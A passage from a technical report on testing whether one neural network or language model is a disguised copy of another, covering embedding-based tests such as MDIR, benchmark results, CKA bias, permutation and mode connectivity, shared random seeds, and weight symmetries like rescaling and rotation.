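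The bound holds exactly as stated, with no missing constant. For a random rotation, the average of the trace raised to the power 2k equals the number of linearly independent tensors with 2k indices that no rotation changes. By a classical theorem, all of these can be built by joining the indices in pairs, so there are at most (2k − 1) × (2k − 3) × … × 1 of them. That product is the average of a standard normal variable raised to the power 2k, and the odd powers average to zero in both cases. No moment of the trace is therefore larger than the corresponding normal one, and Chernoff's inequality gives the bound exp(−c²/2) for every n and every positive c.

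The assumption about unrelated models is less secure. Zhang and Goldstein prove that U is uniformly random when one of the two embedding tables consists of independent normal random numbers, as in a model before training. Their proof requires only that rotating the coordinates leaves the distribution of these numbers unchanged. Plain gradient descent preserves this property because it treats all directions alike. The Adam optimiser, which most language models use, doesn't preserve it because it scales the update of each weight separately. The learned gains in the normalisation steps don't preserve it either.

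Training can therefore make some coordinates special, for example unusually large, and these may match between two unrelated models better than chance. If ten of them matched perfectly, they would add about 10 to the trace. For n = 896, this would raise a typical unrelated pair from 91 to about 101, almost to the threshold. A trace just above the threshold is thus weak evidence, whatever the formula gives. A trace two or three times the threshold is stronger evidence, because a large share of all the coordinates would have to match by accident.

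The null hypothesis also does not hold when two developers happen to start from the same random weights. In a separate experiment, MDIR identified models with a shared random seed as related.

### Noise and real model families

Zhang and Goldstein added random noise to the embeddings of two models and measured both the trace and the model's abilities. For Qwen3-0.6B, with noise in multiples of the typical size of the weights, the results were:

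| Noise | Trace (maximum 1,024) | Cosine with the original | Score on a multiple-choice knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 1 | 50.4% |
| 0.1 | 1,023.98 | 0.995 | 49.7% |
| 0.3 | 1,023.82 | 0.958 | 40.0% |
| 1 | 1,021.96 | 0.707 | 27.1% |
| 3 | 1,005.6 | 0.316 | 25.7% |

Guessing would score about 25%, so noise of strength 1 ruins the model but barely lowers the trace. The cosines follow the formula 1/√(1 + s²) from the previous section exactly. The trace falls much less because each entry of M is a sum over about 150,000 tokens, so most of the noise cancels. With n coordinates and m tokens, the trace should fall by roughly n²s²/4m. At noise 1 this gives 1.7, and the measured loss was 2.0. For Llama-3.2-3B, which has more coordinates and fewer tokens, it gives 18, and the measured loss was 23.6 out of 3,072.

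They also compared 25 well-known models with one another. The method found all the known relationships, including those where the model had changed size. Llama-3.2-1B, which Meta made by pruning Llama-3.1-8B, matched its parent with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁹¹⁸. Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, a mixture-of-experts model whose training started from the weights of the smaller Qwen1.5-1.8B (a practice called upcycling), matched its parent with a p-value of 10⁻³⁶¹⁰⁴⁹. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two large models from different companies, showed no significant match.

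When p-values are this small, the number of comparisons hardly matters. A verifier who compared every pair among a million models would have to multiply each p-value by 5 × 10¹¹, which would make no difference to any of the matches above. Zhang and Goldstein make the same kind of correction when they test a model's layers one by one, multiplying each p-value by the number of layers.

### What the LeaFBench score measures

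In *SoK*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) built LeaFBench to compare methods for tracing language models. Its 149 models come from seven base models with 1.1 billion to 14 billion weights. Thirteen of the 149 serve as originals, and each is paired with all 149, for 1,937 comparisons. A suspect counts as derived if it inherits a substantial part of the original's weights.

Zhang and Goldstein ran MDIR on the benchmark and compared its results with those Shao and colleagues had measured for four other methods. The AUC in the table is the probability that a randomly chosen related pair scores higher than a randomly chosen unrelated pair, so guessing gives 0.5.

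| Method | What it compares | Accuracy | AUC | Related pairs found at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Statistics of the training signal (gradients) | 0.812 | 0.798 | 37.4% |
| REEF | Internal activations on the same texts | 0.892 | 0.896 | 63.4% |
| HuRef | Quantities that relabelling leaves unchanged | 0.992 | 0.994 | 94.3% |
| PDF | How the spread of the attention weights varies from layer to layer | 0.996 | 0.995 | 99.2% |
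| MDIR | Embedding tables | 1.000 | 1.000 | 100% |

Any p-value threshold between 0.001 and 10⁻¹²⁵¹⁰⁵ gives perfect classification. The four black-box methods in the benchmark had AUCs between 0.581 and 0.712.

MDIR's lead over the older weight-based methods is narrower than the table suggests. HuRef and PDF each had an AUC of 1.000 for twelve of the thirteen originals and scored lower only on the smallest model, TinyLlama. The 1,937 comparisons also aren't independent, because all the models descend from seven base models, which form only 21 unrelated pairs.

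More importantly for detecting disguised copies, no model in LeaFBench has had its neurons reordered or its coordinates rotated. The benchmark's thirteen conditions are the unmodified base models, six ways of adapting weights (instruction tuning, fine-tuning, fine-tuning of a small add-on, quantisation, merging and distillation) and six changes that leave the weights alone, such as system prompts, sampling settings and altered outputs. Zhang and Goldstein note that the attention layers in LeaFBench contain no hidden transformations. The perfect score therefore shows only that MDIR recognises adapted models whose coordinates have stayed in place.

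Zhang and Goldstein prove that permuting the columns of the suspect's embedding table, or multiplying the table by a positive number, leaves the trace unchanged. A relabelled copy therefore gets exactly the same p-value as it would have without the relabelling. The proof doesn't extend to general rotations. If the suspect's coordinates differ from the original's by such a rotation, U will be that rotation, which doesn't resemble a permutation, and the trace will look like chance. For this reason, Zhang and Goldstein don't treat an insignificant result on the embeddings as proof of independence, and they also use U itself to compare the other weight matrices.

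### A statistic that finds everything similar

REEF's weak results illustrate how a badly chosen statistic can produce false accusations. REEF uses centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares models without matching their neurons. The verifier runs both models on the same N texts and records d activations per text. For each model, they calculate the inner product of every pair of records, which gives an N × N table of how similar the activations are between texts. CKA subtracts the averages and measures how well the two tables agree, from 0 to 1. Relabelling the neurons or rotating the activations changes no inner product, so it doesn't affect the score.

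Unrelated activations can score high because of the diagonal of each table, where each text is compared with itself. If the activations were independent random numbers with variance 1, each diagonal entry would be about d and every other entry only about ±√d, or about 8,192 and ±90 when d = 8,192. The two tables then agree simply because every text resembles itself in both. For random activations, the score is about d/(d + N), where N is the number of texts. With 200 texts and 8,192 dimensions this is 0.976, which is also the value Tang and colleagues measured on unrelated random data.

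Other researchers have met the same problem. *Network of Theseus* (2025) reports a CKA of 0.98 between blocks of a trained GPT-2 Large and blocks of an untrained GPT-2 Small, and attributes it to the diagonal. *DOCS* (2025) proves that CKA without the centring step has the same value for any two orthogonal matrices. That value is 1, so two random rotations would count as identical.

A debiased version of CKA leaves out the diagonal of each similarity matrix and adjusts the averages to account for this. On Tang and colleagues' random data, it lowered the score from 0.976 to 0.001.

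But similar activations are still not a safe basis for an accusation. Tang and colleagues took seven language models that don't descend from one another and compared their activations on 200 questions with the debiased score. The pairs scored between 0.61 and 0.80, with an average of 0.69. REEF treats a score below 0.5 as a sign that two models are unrelated, and every pair scored higher than that. When they kept the models' designs but replaced all the weights with random ones, the average fell to 0.46, so most of the similarity above that level came from training. This is probably because models trained on similar text learn similar representations.

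In a further test with the base and instruction-following versions of each model, the debiased scores averaged 0.646 for unrelated pairs and 0.801 for related ones, but the two groups overlapped. For example, Qwen3-1.7B scored higher with the unrelated Qwen2.5-7B (0.685) than with its own instruction-following version (0.674). Random numbers are therefore the wrong null distribution for activations, and the verifier has to compare the score with those of unrelated trained models.

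*ATTNDIFF* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) still uses ordinary CKA. It applies it to changes in a model's attention when one word of a prompt is replaced by another that reverses the meaning. It uses 60 such pairs of prompts and, for a model like Llama-2-7B, about 3,000 numbers per pair. If those numbers were independent, unrelated models would score about 0.98. The reported scores for unrelated model families are below 0.22, probably because the numbers are strongly correlated, so the bias depends on correlations in the data as well as its dimensions.

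Another limitation of their method is that it can give a high score when one model learned from another's outputs without copying its weights. It gives the merged model FuseLLM-7B a score of about 0.79 with both OpenLLaMA-2-7B and MPT-7B, which contributed to it through their outputs. A direct comparison of the weights gives 0.02 and 0. Zhang, Xu and colleagues count the high scores as a success because both models did contribute, but they would be false alarms in a test whose null hypothesis is that the models had independent starting weights.

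### Assignment and debiased CKA together

Debiased CKA works much better on weights than on activations. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AWM*, combine it with linear assignment:

1. Take the tokens that both vocabularies contain, and calculate the cosine between every column of one embedding table and every column of the other.
2. Use linear assignment on the absolute values of the cosines to pair the columns, and read off from the sign of each matched cosine whether that coordinate has been flipped.
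3. Apply the pairing and the signs to the attention weights that compare tokens with one another (the query and key matrices).
4. Calculate the debiased CKA for each of these matrices in each layer, and average the absolute values.

The assignment undoes permutations and sign flips of the residual stream. CKA is unaffected by the rotations that are possible inside an attention layer, so the method doesn't have to reconstruct them. The comparison takes less than 30 seconds on one graphics card.

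MDIR's trace adds up the entries of U with their signs, so flipped coordinates lower it. MDIR could avoid this by using absolute values. Allowing for either sign would multiply the number of candidate pairings by 2ⁿ, but for n = 896 this would raise the threshold only from 102 to 108.

Zeng and colleagues tested 60 related pairs, ten for each of six kinds of change, including reinforcement learning, pruning and further training on up to 5.5 trillion tokens. They also tested 90 unrelated pairs, drawn from ten models with about 7 billion weights and ten with about 13 billion. Their method separated the two groups completely, with an AUC of 1.000. HuRef and PDF both scored 0.957, a plain position-by-position cosine similarity scored 0.860, and REEF scored 0.778.

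Much of the difference comes from the unrelated pairs. Their average similarity was 0.49% for the smaller models and 0.26% for the larger ones, and the highest was 1.5%. With REEF, the averages were 42% and 47%, and many unrelated pairs scored above 80%. The larger versions of LLaMA 2 and OpenLLaMA, which were trained separately, scored 96.2% with each other.

Zeng and colleagues report how many standard deviations each related pair lies above the average unrelated pair, rather than a p-value. Ordinary fine-tuning gives about 355. These figures can't be reliably converted into odds, because the spread is estimated from 90 pairs that share only 20 models, and nothing shows that the scores follow a normal distribution. Even if all 90 pairs were independent, finding no false alarms among them would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. The gap between the groups does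 support the method, since most derivatives score tens of percentage points above every unrelated pair.

The gap between related and unrelated models can be small. The one-billion-weight model that Meta pruned from Llama 3 is only 12 standard deviations above the average, or about 3.8% similarity, compared with 1.5% for the highest unrelated pair. For a pruned model like this, MDIR's p-value of 10⁻⁶⁹¹⁸ is clearer evidence.

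### Detecting a relation without finding the pairing

A verifier can sometimes detect that two layers are related even when there is too much noise to match their neurons correctly. The previous section gave the noise levels at which matching is still possible.

Zeynep K and Bobak Nazer studied this question in 2022 for two databases, each with n rows and d normally distributed entries per row. The null hypothesis is that the databases are independent. The alternative is that each row of one has a partner in the other with correlation ρ, but the order of the rows is unknown. If the rows are neurons and the entries are their weights from a layer whose neuron order is known, ρ is the cosine similarity between a neuron's weights and those of its altered version.

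The test adds up the rows of each database, which gives two lists of d numbers, and measures the correlation between the lists. The order of the rows doesn't affect a sum, so the test doesn't need to find the right pairing of rows or account for the n! possible ones. The two lists have the same correlation ρ as the matched rows, and chance alone produces a correlation of about 1/√d, so detection works when ρ² is well above 1/d.

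For neurons with 512 weights, a cosine similarity of about 0.14 is enough for a typical p-value of 0.001, while finding every neuron's partner in a layer of 512 neurons requires 0.22. With 1,536 weights per neuron, detection is possible at about 0.08.

Dor Elimelech and Wasim Huleihel proved in 2023 that the simple test is close to the best possible. If ρ²d tends to zero as d grows, no test does better than guessing, however many rows there are. So giving each neuron more weights helps to detect a very faint relation, but adding neurons to the layer doesn't.

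These theorems assume independent random entries, and summing the rows is a risky shortcut for trained networks. Two unrelated networks trained on the same inputs may weight those inputs similarly on average, which would raise the statistic without any copying. Before using the test in a dispute, a verifier would have to calibrate it on trained networks known to be unrelated.

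## Do separately trained networks become relabelled copies of each other?

A relabelling test is useful only if it doesn't flag networks that were trained independently. If training always produced the same network apart from the order of its neurons, two companies that trained the same design from different random starting weights would end up with relabelled copies of each other, and the test would give a false positive. Since 2021, researchers have collected a good deal of evidence that suitably reordering the neurons of separately trained networks often makes it possible to average their weights and get a network that still works. This is a much weaker property than having the same weights.

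### The permutation conjecture

Averaging two networks means taking the mean of the two weights in each position. This can change the output even when one network is a relabelled copy of the other. The toy network from the first section gives 5 and 15 for the inputs (3, 2) and (1, 3). Averaging it with its swapped version makes neurons 1 and 3 identical, with incoming weights 0.5 and 0.5, bias 0.5 and outgoing weight 2, and the output becomes 7 for both inputs. Putting the neurons back in order first avoids this, because the two networks are then identical and averaging them changes nothing.

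Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, conjectured that neuron order is also what stops separately trained networks from averaging well. For a wide enough design, they proposed, one can permute most of the networks that ordinary training produces so that averaging any two of them costs almost nothing. They measure the cost by the loss barrier. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two sets of weights and L is the error, the barrier is

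B(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α of [ L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − αL(θ₁) − (1 − α)L(θ₂) ]

where α runs from 0 to 1. The first term is the error of a blend of the two networks, and the other two give the error one would expect from mixing their separate errors in the same proportion. If two image classifiers are each right 93% of the time and the worst blend is right 77% of the time, the barrier is 16 percentage points.

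Without permutation, the barrier is usually large. Entezari and colleagues measured a barrier of about 90 percentage points for both VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten classes. Random guessing gets 90% of those wrong, so the averaged networks did about as badly as guessing. A network with one hidden layer of 1,024 neurons, trained on handwritten digits, had a barrier of only about 2 points.

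Networks this size have too many permutations to try them all, so Entezari and colleagues tested the conjecture indirectly. They trained more than 3,000 networks and compared the barriers between separate training runs with the barriers between random relabellings of a single trained network. The two behaved similarly across designs, widths, depths and datasets. This should worry a verifier, because separate runs look just like relabelled copies by this measure. But the comparison covers only what happens when networks are averaged, and the proof covers only wide networks with one hidden layer and random, untrained weights.

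The formal statement of the conjecture is also stronger than the informal one, apparently unintentionally. It permutes only one of the two networks, and the permutation may not depend on the other. If the other network is the unpermuted first one, then a network averages well with its own permuted version, which also averages well with every other trained network. So two straight segments would connect any two trained networks, even if neither is permuted. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out this odd consequence and proposes definitions closer to the intended meaning.

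### Which networks average well after matching

The best-known evidence for the conjecture still comes from Ainsworth and colleagues, whose matching algorithm the report described earlier. After matching, separately trained digit classifiers had no barrier between them. On CIFAR-10, a clear barrier remained for ResNet-20 and VGG-16 at their normal widths but disappeared for very wide ResNets. By a later count, removing the barrier required making ResNet-20 32 times its normal width and VGG-16 four times. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, matching lowered the barrier by 67% but didn't remove it.

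The conjecture therefore fails, or at least lacks support, for networks of ordinary width. Ainsworth and colleagues suggest that either their algorithm misses good permutations at this width or some other symmetry matters. They also constructed weights that solve their task but that no permutation can connect, so whether a permutation can connect two networks depends on how they were trained as well as their architecture.

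Two networks can be matched and merged even when they were trained on different data and neither is a copy of the other. Ainsworth and colleagues trained one network mostly on the first 50 of CIFAR-100's 100 classes and another mostly on the last 50. After matching, the merged network had a lower loss on the combined data than either original, though not a higher accuracy.

Part of the remaining barrier turned out to have a simple cause. Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022), in *REPAIR*, found that the activations in an averaged network vary less and less from input to input as one goes deeper. In a 35-layer network they were nearly constant by the end, so the network could hardly distinguish one input from another. The reason is that matched neurons from separate training runs are only loosely similar. Their activations typically have a correlation ρ of about 0.4, and averaging two such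 neurons leaves a variance of

(1 + ρ)/2 = 0.7

times the original, a loss of 30% in the first layer alone. Rescaling each neuron in the averaged network to its proper variance cut the barrier for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 by 90%, to 1.5 points. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet it fell from 76 points to 20.

For a verifier, the correlation of 0.4 matters more than the repair, because every neuron in an exact relabelled copy has a correlation of 1 with its partner and needs no rescaling.

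Zhan, Li and Wu have since made some theoretical progress on a small case in *Analyzing the Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity*, which studies ReLU networks with one hidden layer that learn to imitate a fixed "teacher" network. They found that as width increases, the barrier after permutation falls, rises and then falls again, a pattern called double descent.

### A low barrier with very different weights

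A low barrier would be easy to explain if matching brought the two sets of weights close together. Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, measured whether it does. They trained pairs of networks from different random seeds, searched for the permutation that minimises the distance between the weights, and repeated this five times for each design. The last column of the table converts their distances into cosine similarity, assuming that the two networks have weights of equal overall size and a cosine of 0 before matching.

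| Network and task | Distance before matching | Distance after matching | Reduction | Loss barrier after matching | Implied cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10 | 799.5 | 746.5 | 6.6% | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 710.8 | 661.1 | 7.0% | 0.17 | 0.13 |
| Plain network, clothing images | 121.9 | 100.0 | 17.9% | −0.18 | 0.33 |
| Plain network, digits | 81.2 | 64.8 | 20.3% | −0.03 | 0.36 |

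A negative barrier means that the average had a lower loss than the networks it came from. Matching would reduce the distance to 0 for an exact relabelled copy. Here the best permutation found removes at most a fifth of the distance, yet the barriers are close to zero. The implied cosines are far below the 0.64 that remained after the long retraining that produced Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

With layers of several hundred neurons, the best pairing of purely random weights would score well below the scores of 0.33 and 0.36. Separately trained networks that solve the same small task resemble each other somewhat after matching, so a p-value calculated from random weights could make an independently trained network look like a copy. As with activations, it is safer to compare the suspect with unrelated trained networks.

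Ito and colleagues attribute the low barriers to which parts of the weights match. A weight matrix can be split into a sum of simple pieces, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength called the singular value. The strongest pieces produce most of a layer's output on real inputs, and matching aligns mainly those, leaving the many weak ones pointing in unrelated directions. On an alignment scale where a relabelled copy scores 1, pairs of separately trained VGG-11 networks and pairs of ResNet-20 networks reached only about 0.2.

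Reordering neurons doesn't change a matrix's singular values, so a relabelled copy has the same singular values as the original. In the same experiments, however, ten networks trained from ten different seeds also had almost identical singular values in their hidden layers. A test that compared singular values instead of matching neurons would therefore wrongly identify all ten as copies of each other.

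A second way of choosing the permutation ignores the distance between the weights and searches directly for the permutation that gives the averaged network the lowest loss. For VGG-11, this gave a barrier of 0.06, about as good as before, but it did not bring the weights any closer, as the distance went from 799.5 to 799.8.

It is even possible to do without a permutation. Ito, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, averaged very wide networks from separate runs exactly as they were:

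| Network (times normal width) | Accuracy lost with no permutation | Accuracy lost after weight matching |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 (16), CIFAR-10 | 1.3 points | 7.0 points |
| ResNet-20 (32), CIFAR-10 | 2.7 points | 5.1 points |

Shuffling the neurons at random before averaging also did little harm. Only a few neurons in these very wide networks do much, and the active neurons of one network mostly line up with inactive neurons in the other. The average therefore contains both networks at reduced strength and behaves like an ensemble of the two. Its output scores are smaller, so the loss is low only after rescaling them. This result depends on strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. With a penalty of 0.0001 instead of the 0.003 usual in these experiments, the barriers were large again.

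So two networks can have a low loss barrier between them even when no neuron of one corresponds to any neuron of the other. A low barrier between a suspect and the original is therefore very weak evidence of copying.

### Designs that fix where features go

Separate training runs of a standard network put the same feature in different neurons because the starting weights are random, so the neurons have to be matched. But some designs treat neurons unequally from the start, for example by holding randomly chosen weights constant or leaving out certain connections.

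Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, worked out when design differences between neurons lead the same neuron to learn the same feature in every run. Their criterion is how large a neuron's trainable weights must be to compute the feature. Training favours small weights, so if one neuron can compute the feature with small weights and the others need much larger ones, that neuron tends to learn it every time. Some design differences have little effect. For example, a neuron with no connection to a certain pixel can often reconstruct it from neighbouring pixels, because real images vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels suggests. Such neurons remain practically interchangeable.

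This affects the shuffle test, which relies on every order of the neurons being equally likely. If two companies use a design with the same built-in inequalities, their neurons may line up without any copying, and the test could wrongly indicate copying.

### Two seeds and two datasets

The experiments above mostly use small image classifiers. For language models, the most direct evidence comes from Zhang and Goldstein, who trained four models, each with 291 million weights and 12 layers. Two models started from random seed 2 and two from seed 3. In each pair, one model trained on 12.05 billion tokens of general web text and the other on 4.61 billion tokens of mathematical text.

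They then ran MDIR, their test based on embedding tables, on the models. Models with the same seed clearly matched, each coordinate of one corresponding to the same coordinate of the other, even though they had trained on entirely different text. Models with different seeds showed no significant match, even when they had trained on the same data.

The one faint resemblance between models with different seeds was a block-shaped pattern in the matrices that compare the insides of their attention layers, but the p-values were not significant. Zhang and Goldstein suggest that models trained on the same data may develop similar attention features without their weights becoming related. They tested only four small models of a single design, but the result agrees with their larger comparison of well-known models.

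They also offer a reason why the starting weights remain visible for so long. Reordering or rotating all the coordinates of the residual stream together, and adjusting every matrix to fit, leaves the model's outputs and error unchanged. Training follows the slope of the error, which is zero in these directions, so the model keeps the coordinate system from its random start while everything that affects the outputs changes. The argument isn't exact for the Adam optimiser, but in practice the match survives training with Adam.

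### When two models share their starting weights

The experiment also shows how an honest developer could fail the test. Random starting weights come from a pseudo-random number generator, which gives the same numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. Two teams that use the same training code, design and seed will therefore begin with identical weights. If they then train separately, MDIR reports a relation even though neither team used anything the other had learned. Zhang and Goldstein define such models as homologous, which is reasonable for a question about weights but isn't what an owner means by theft.

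Tong, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *SeedPrints* that an untrained language model already favours certain tokens, and that its random starting weights alone determine which. These preferences stay stable and measurable throughout training, so training doesn't erase the traces of a shared seed. Tong and colleagues argue that most earlier methods faced an easier task, because their tests only involved recognising a finished model after fine-tuning.

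*Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) describes a comparison in which the verifier averages each model's outputs over many inputs, finds the coordinates with the highest averages, and tests whether the two models share them. If the outputs are the scores for each token, relabelling can't hide the pattern, because it doesn't change which score belongs to which token. The method requires running both models, and according to Zhang and Goldstein it can't compare models with different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens.

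The seed also affects the ordinary text a model writes. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, trained models on exactly the same data and could still tell which model had written a given text, sometimes even when only the seed differed.

If the seed and initialisation code are available, a verifier can distinguish a shared start from a copy by regenerating the starting weights and comparing both networks with them. Suppose each network has a cosine of 0.8 with the starting weights and their training moved them in unrelated directions. Their cosine with each other should then be about 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A cosine of 0.95 would mean that they also share much of their training. The rule is rough, because training on similar data from the same start may move the weights in similar directions, so it helps to train a few small networks from one start and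 measure how similar their weights are.

The other clue is the order of the neurons, which training doesn't change. If the suspect matches the original only after the verifier reorders its neurons, a shared seed can't fully explain the match. Either a person or a file format conversion rearranged the weights after training began, and the suspect's developer should be able to say which.

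## Which changes keep the function but are not relabellings?

A relabelling rearranges a network's parameters without changing their values. Other changes alter the values, sometimes for every weight, but the network still gives the same output for every input. A graph isomorphism test checks whether weights are equal, so it returns "no" for such a copy. The verifier has to either undo the change before comparing the networks or compare quantities that the change can't affect.

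### Rescaled and sign-flipped neurons

Doubling the input to a ReLU doubles its output. If we multiply a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 2, its activation doubles, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the effect. In the toy network from the first section, neuron 1 has incoming weights 2 and −1, bias 0 and outgoing weight 1. If these become 4, −2, 0 and 0.5, its activation for the input (3, 2) rises from 4 to 8, but it still adds 4 to the output. Any positive factor works, and the factor can differ between neurons.

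Tanh has no such property for doubling, but changing the sign of its input changes the sign of its output. So one can flip the signs of a tanh neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights all together. Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Monomial Matrix Group Equivariant Neural Functional Networks*, prove that these are the only possibilities of this type. They look for invertible matrices A with σ(Ax) = Aσ(x) for every x, which means that A can move from one side of the activation function to the other. For ReLU, A must be a permutation combined with positive rescaling. For tanh and sine, it must be a permutation combined with sign flips. The rule for a whole network is therefore the relabelling rule with an extra diagonal matrix Dₗ of factors or signs for each hidden layer:

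Wₗ′ = DₗPₗ Wₗ (Dₗ₋₁Pₗ₋₁)⁻¹ and bₗ′ = DₗPₗ bₗ

The inputs and outputs keep their scale, so D₀ and D_L are identity matrices. The theorem covers one activation layer at a time, and deep ReLU networks can have hidden symmetries that don't follow this rule.

Which rescalings preserve the function depends on the type of neuron. A spiking neuron fires when its accumulated input reaches a threshold, so rescaling its weights alone changes when it fires. In *MeMark*, this changed the output scores by up to 5.1, but rescaling the threshold by the same factor preserved both the function and the watermark. Many language models have feed-forward neurons that multiply two weighted sums, only one of which goes through an activation function. The other sum can be multiplied by any non-zero factor, positive or negative, if the outgoing weights are divided by the same factor.

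To remove the scaling, the verifier normalises each network, starting from the inputs:

1. Calculate the length of each hidden neuron's row of incoming weights and bias.
2. Divide the row by its length and multiply the neuron's outgoing weights by the same number.
3. Go on to the next layer, whose incoming weights now include the correction.

Neuron 1 of the toy network has a row of length √5 ≈ 2.24, so its normalised row is (0.894, −0.447, 0) and its outgoing weight becomes 2.24. The rescaled version has a row of length 4.47, which gives the same normalised row and an outgoing weight of 0.5 × 4.47 = 2.24. Once the rows are normalised, the verifier can sort or match the neurons as before.

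The second step also catches uncompensated rescaling. De Sousa Trias and colleagues used such rescaling to disable a pedestrian detector without lowering any cosine similarity. Normalising would have moved the extra factor into the outgoing weights, where it would be detectable.

Sign flips need one more rule, for example that the first non-zero entry of each row must be positive. A small first entry can change sign by accident in an altered copy, so matching neurons by the absolute value of their cosine similarity and then reading off the signs is safer.

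The division and multiplication used in normalising introduce rounding errors in the last digits, so two parties can't rely on comparing digests of their normalised files. The verifier has to allow a small tolerance when comparing the numbers.

In image networks, the factor applies to a whole convolutional filter, a small grid of weights that acts as a neuron. Tang, Chen and colleagues hide a watermark in the frequency components of these filters in *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning* (2025). They prove that rescaling a filter multiplies its components by the same factor and that reordering filters only reorders the components, so normalising and matching would also recover this watermark.

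### Rotating the residual stream

The residual stream of a transformer allows much larger changes than its feed-forward neurons do. No activation function acts directly on its coordinates, because every layer first takes weighted sums of them. Rotating the stream and the weights in the same way leaves these sums unchanged. If x is the stream, written as a row, and U is a rotation (here again including mirror reflections), the new model uses xU instead of x. Each matrix W that reads from the stream becomes UᵀW, and each matrix that writes to it is multiplied by U on the right. Since UUᵀ is the identity, xU · UᵀW = xW.

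Only the normalisation steps could interfere with a rotation. Recent models usually use RMSNorm, which divides the stream by its root mean square. A rotation doesn't change the length of a vector, so rotating before or after dividing gives the same result. Zhang and Goldstein also prove that only rotations have this property. RMSNorm always produces vectors of one fixed length, so a matrix that commutes with it must preserve length. Older models such as GPT-2 use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates. A permitted rotation must therefore either leave the direction in which all coordinates are equal unchanged or reverse it.

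The learned gains seem to rule out almost all rotations. A gain multiplies each coordinate after the normalisation, so the gains form a diagonal matrix G between the stream and the next weight matrix. If the weights become UᵀW, the new gains have to be UᵀGU, which must also be diagonal because the file stores only one gain per coordinate. With gains of 2 and 3 and a 45-degree rotation, UᵀGU has 2.5 on the diagonal and ±0.5 off it, so the rotation isn't allowed. Only coordinates whose gains are equal in every normalisation step can mix. Sweeney's five models have no such coordinates, which leaves only reorderings and sign flips.

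That limit holds only if the gains and weights are kept separate. The next layer uses just their product GW, so a model with gains of 1 and weights GW computes the same function, and in that form any rotation is possible. The verifier should therefore multiply the gains into the weight matrices of both models before comparing them. The exception is a design that normalises a layer's output just before adding it to the stream. The gains do restrict the rotation there, because no weight matrix follows them.

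The verifier can test for a rotation by solving for it. If the suspect's embedding table is E′ = EU plus some noise, the polar decomposition of EᵀE′, the second step of MDIR, gives the best-fitting rotation. The evidence is how well this rotation fits, since any two tables have a best-fitting one. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, a rotation of 896 coordinates has about 401,000 free numbers to fit an embedding table of about 136 million. After the best rotation, the cosine between the original table and the suspect's is 1 for an exact copy, but would be only about 0.07 for two unrelated tables of random numbers of this size. Trained tables aren't random, so the verifier should also measure the cosine for unrelated trained models.

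Zhang and Goldstein also use the fitted rotation to look for matches in the attention and feed-forward matrices. They warn that their numerical methods may still miss some combinations of changes.

The other approach compares Gram matrices, which avoids having to find the rotation. The Gram matrix EEᵀ contains the inner product of every pair of token rows, and a rotated copy has the same one, since E′E′ᵀ = EUUᵀEᵀ = EEᵀ. For example, the rows (3, 4) and (1, 0) have inner product 3. Turning both by 90 degrees gives (−4, 3) and (0, 1), whose inner product is also 3. A sample of 1,000 shared tokens gives about 500,000 different entries to compare. Two tables of the same size with the same Gram matrix differ only by a rotation, so the full matrix preserves everything about the table except its orientation. But tokens with related meanings tend to have similar rows in any trained model, so a rough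 resemblance between two Gram matrices is weak evidence of copying.

### Changes of basis inside attention heads

Each attention head also has internal channels whose coordinates can be changed. The head computes queries and keys from the stream using the matrices W_Q and W_K, and scores how relevant one token is to another by the inner product of a query and a key. For any invertible matrix C, replacing W_Q with W_QC and W_K with W_K(C⁻¹)ᵀ gives the same scores, because C and C⁻¹ cancel. The head's values, the information it passes on, can be changed in a similar way if the output matrix that writes them to the stream is changed to compensate.

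How much freedom there is depends on the way the model marks the positions of tokens. Rotary position encoding turns each pair of channels at its own speed from token to token. The matrix C has to commute with all these turns, so it can't mix channels from different pairs. Within a pair, the only matrices that commute with every turn are a turn combined with a stretch. Some models also normalise queries and keys (QK-norm), with a gain for each channel, which removes nearly all the freedom that is left. For a head with 64 channels:

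| Matrices | Permitted changes of basis | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys, no rotary encoding | Any invertible matrix | 4,096 |
| Queries and keys, rotary encoding | One turn and one stretch for each pair | 64 |
| Queries and keys, rotary encoding and QK-norm | Little more than flipping the signs of whole pairs | None |
| Values and output | Any invertible matrix | 4,096 |

Zhang and Goldstein allow each channel its own sign in the third case, but with rotary encoding both channels of a pair have to flip together. Flipping only one reflects the pair, which reverses its rotation and changes the attention scores between tokens at different positions.

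The verifier doesn't have to find the change of basis C, because C cancels in the product W_QW_Kᵀ and its counterpart cancels in the product of the value and output matrices. With rotary encoding, the verifier can run a finer test by comparing W_QW_Kᵀ separately for each pair of channels. Solving for the change of basis is harder. Zhang and Goldstein's method finds it when it is a rotation, but they don't guarantee that the method works for the values, where the change of basis can be any invertible matrix.

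### Fingerprints that need no matching

Products like W_QW_Kᵀ don't change when an attention head's basis changes. Rotating or relabelling the residual stream still affects them, but one more step removes that effect too. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) uses this to fingerprint each language model without matching neurons.

Let W_Q and W_K have one row for each residual coordinate, and let X = W_QW_Kᵀ. In a copy that someone has changed in both ways, W_Q′ = UᵀW_QC and W_K′ = UᵀW_K(C⁻¹)ᵀ, so

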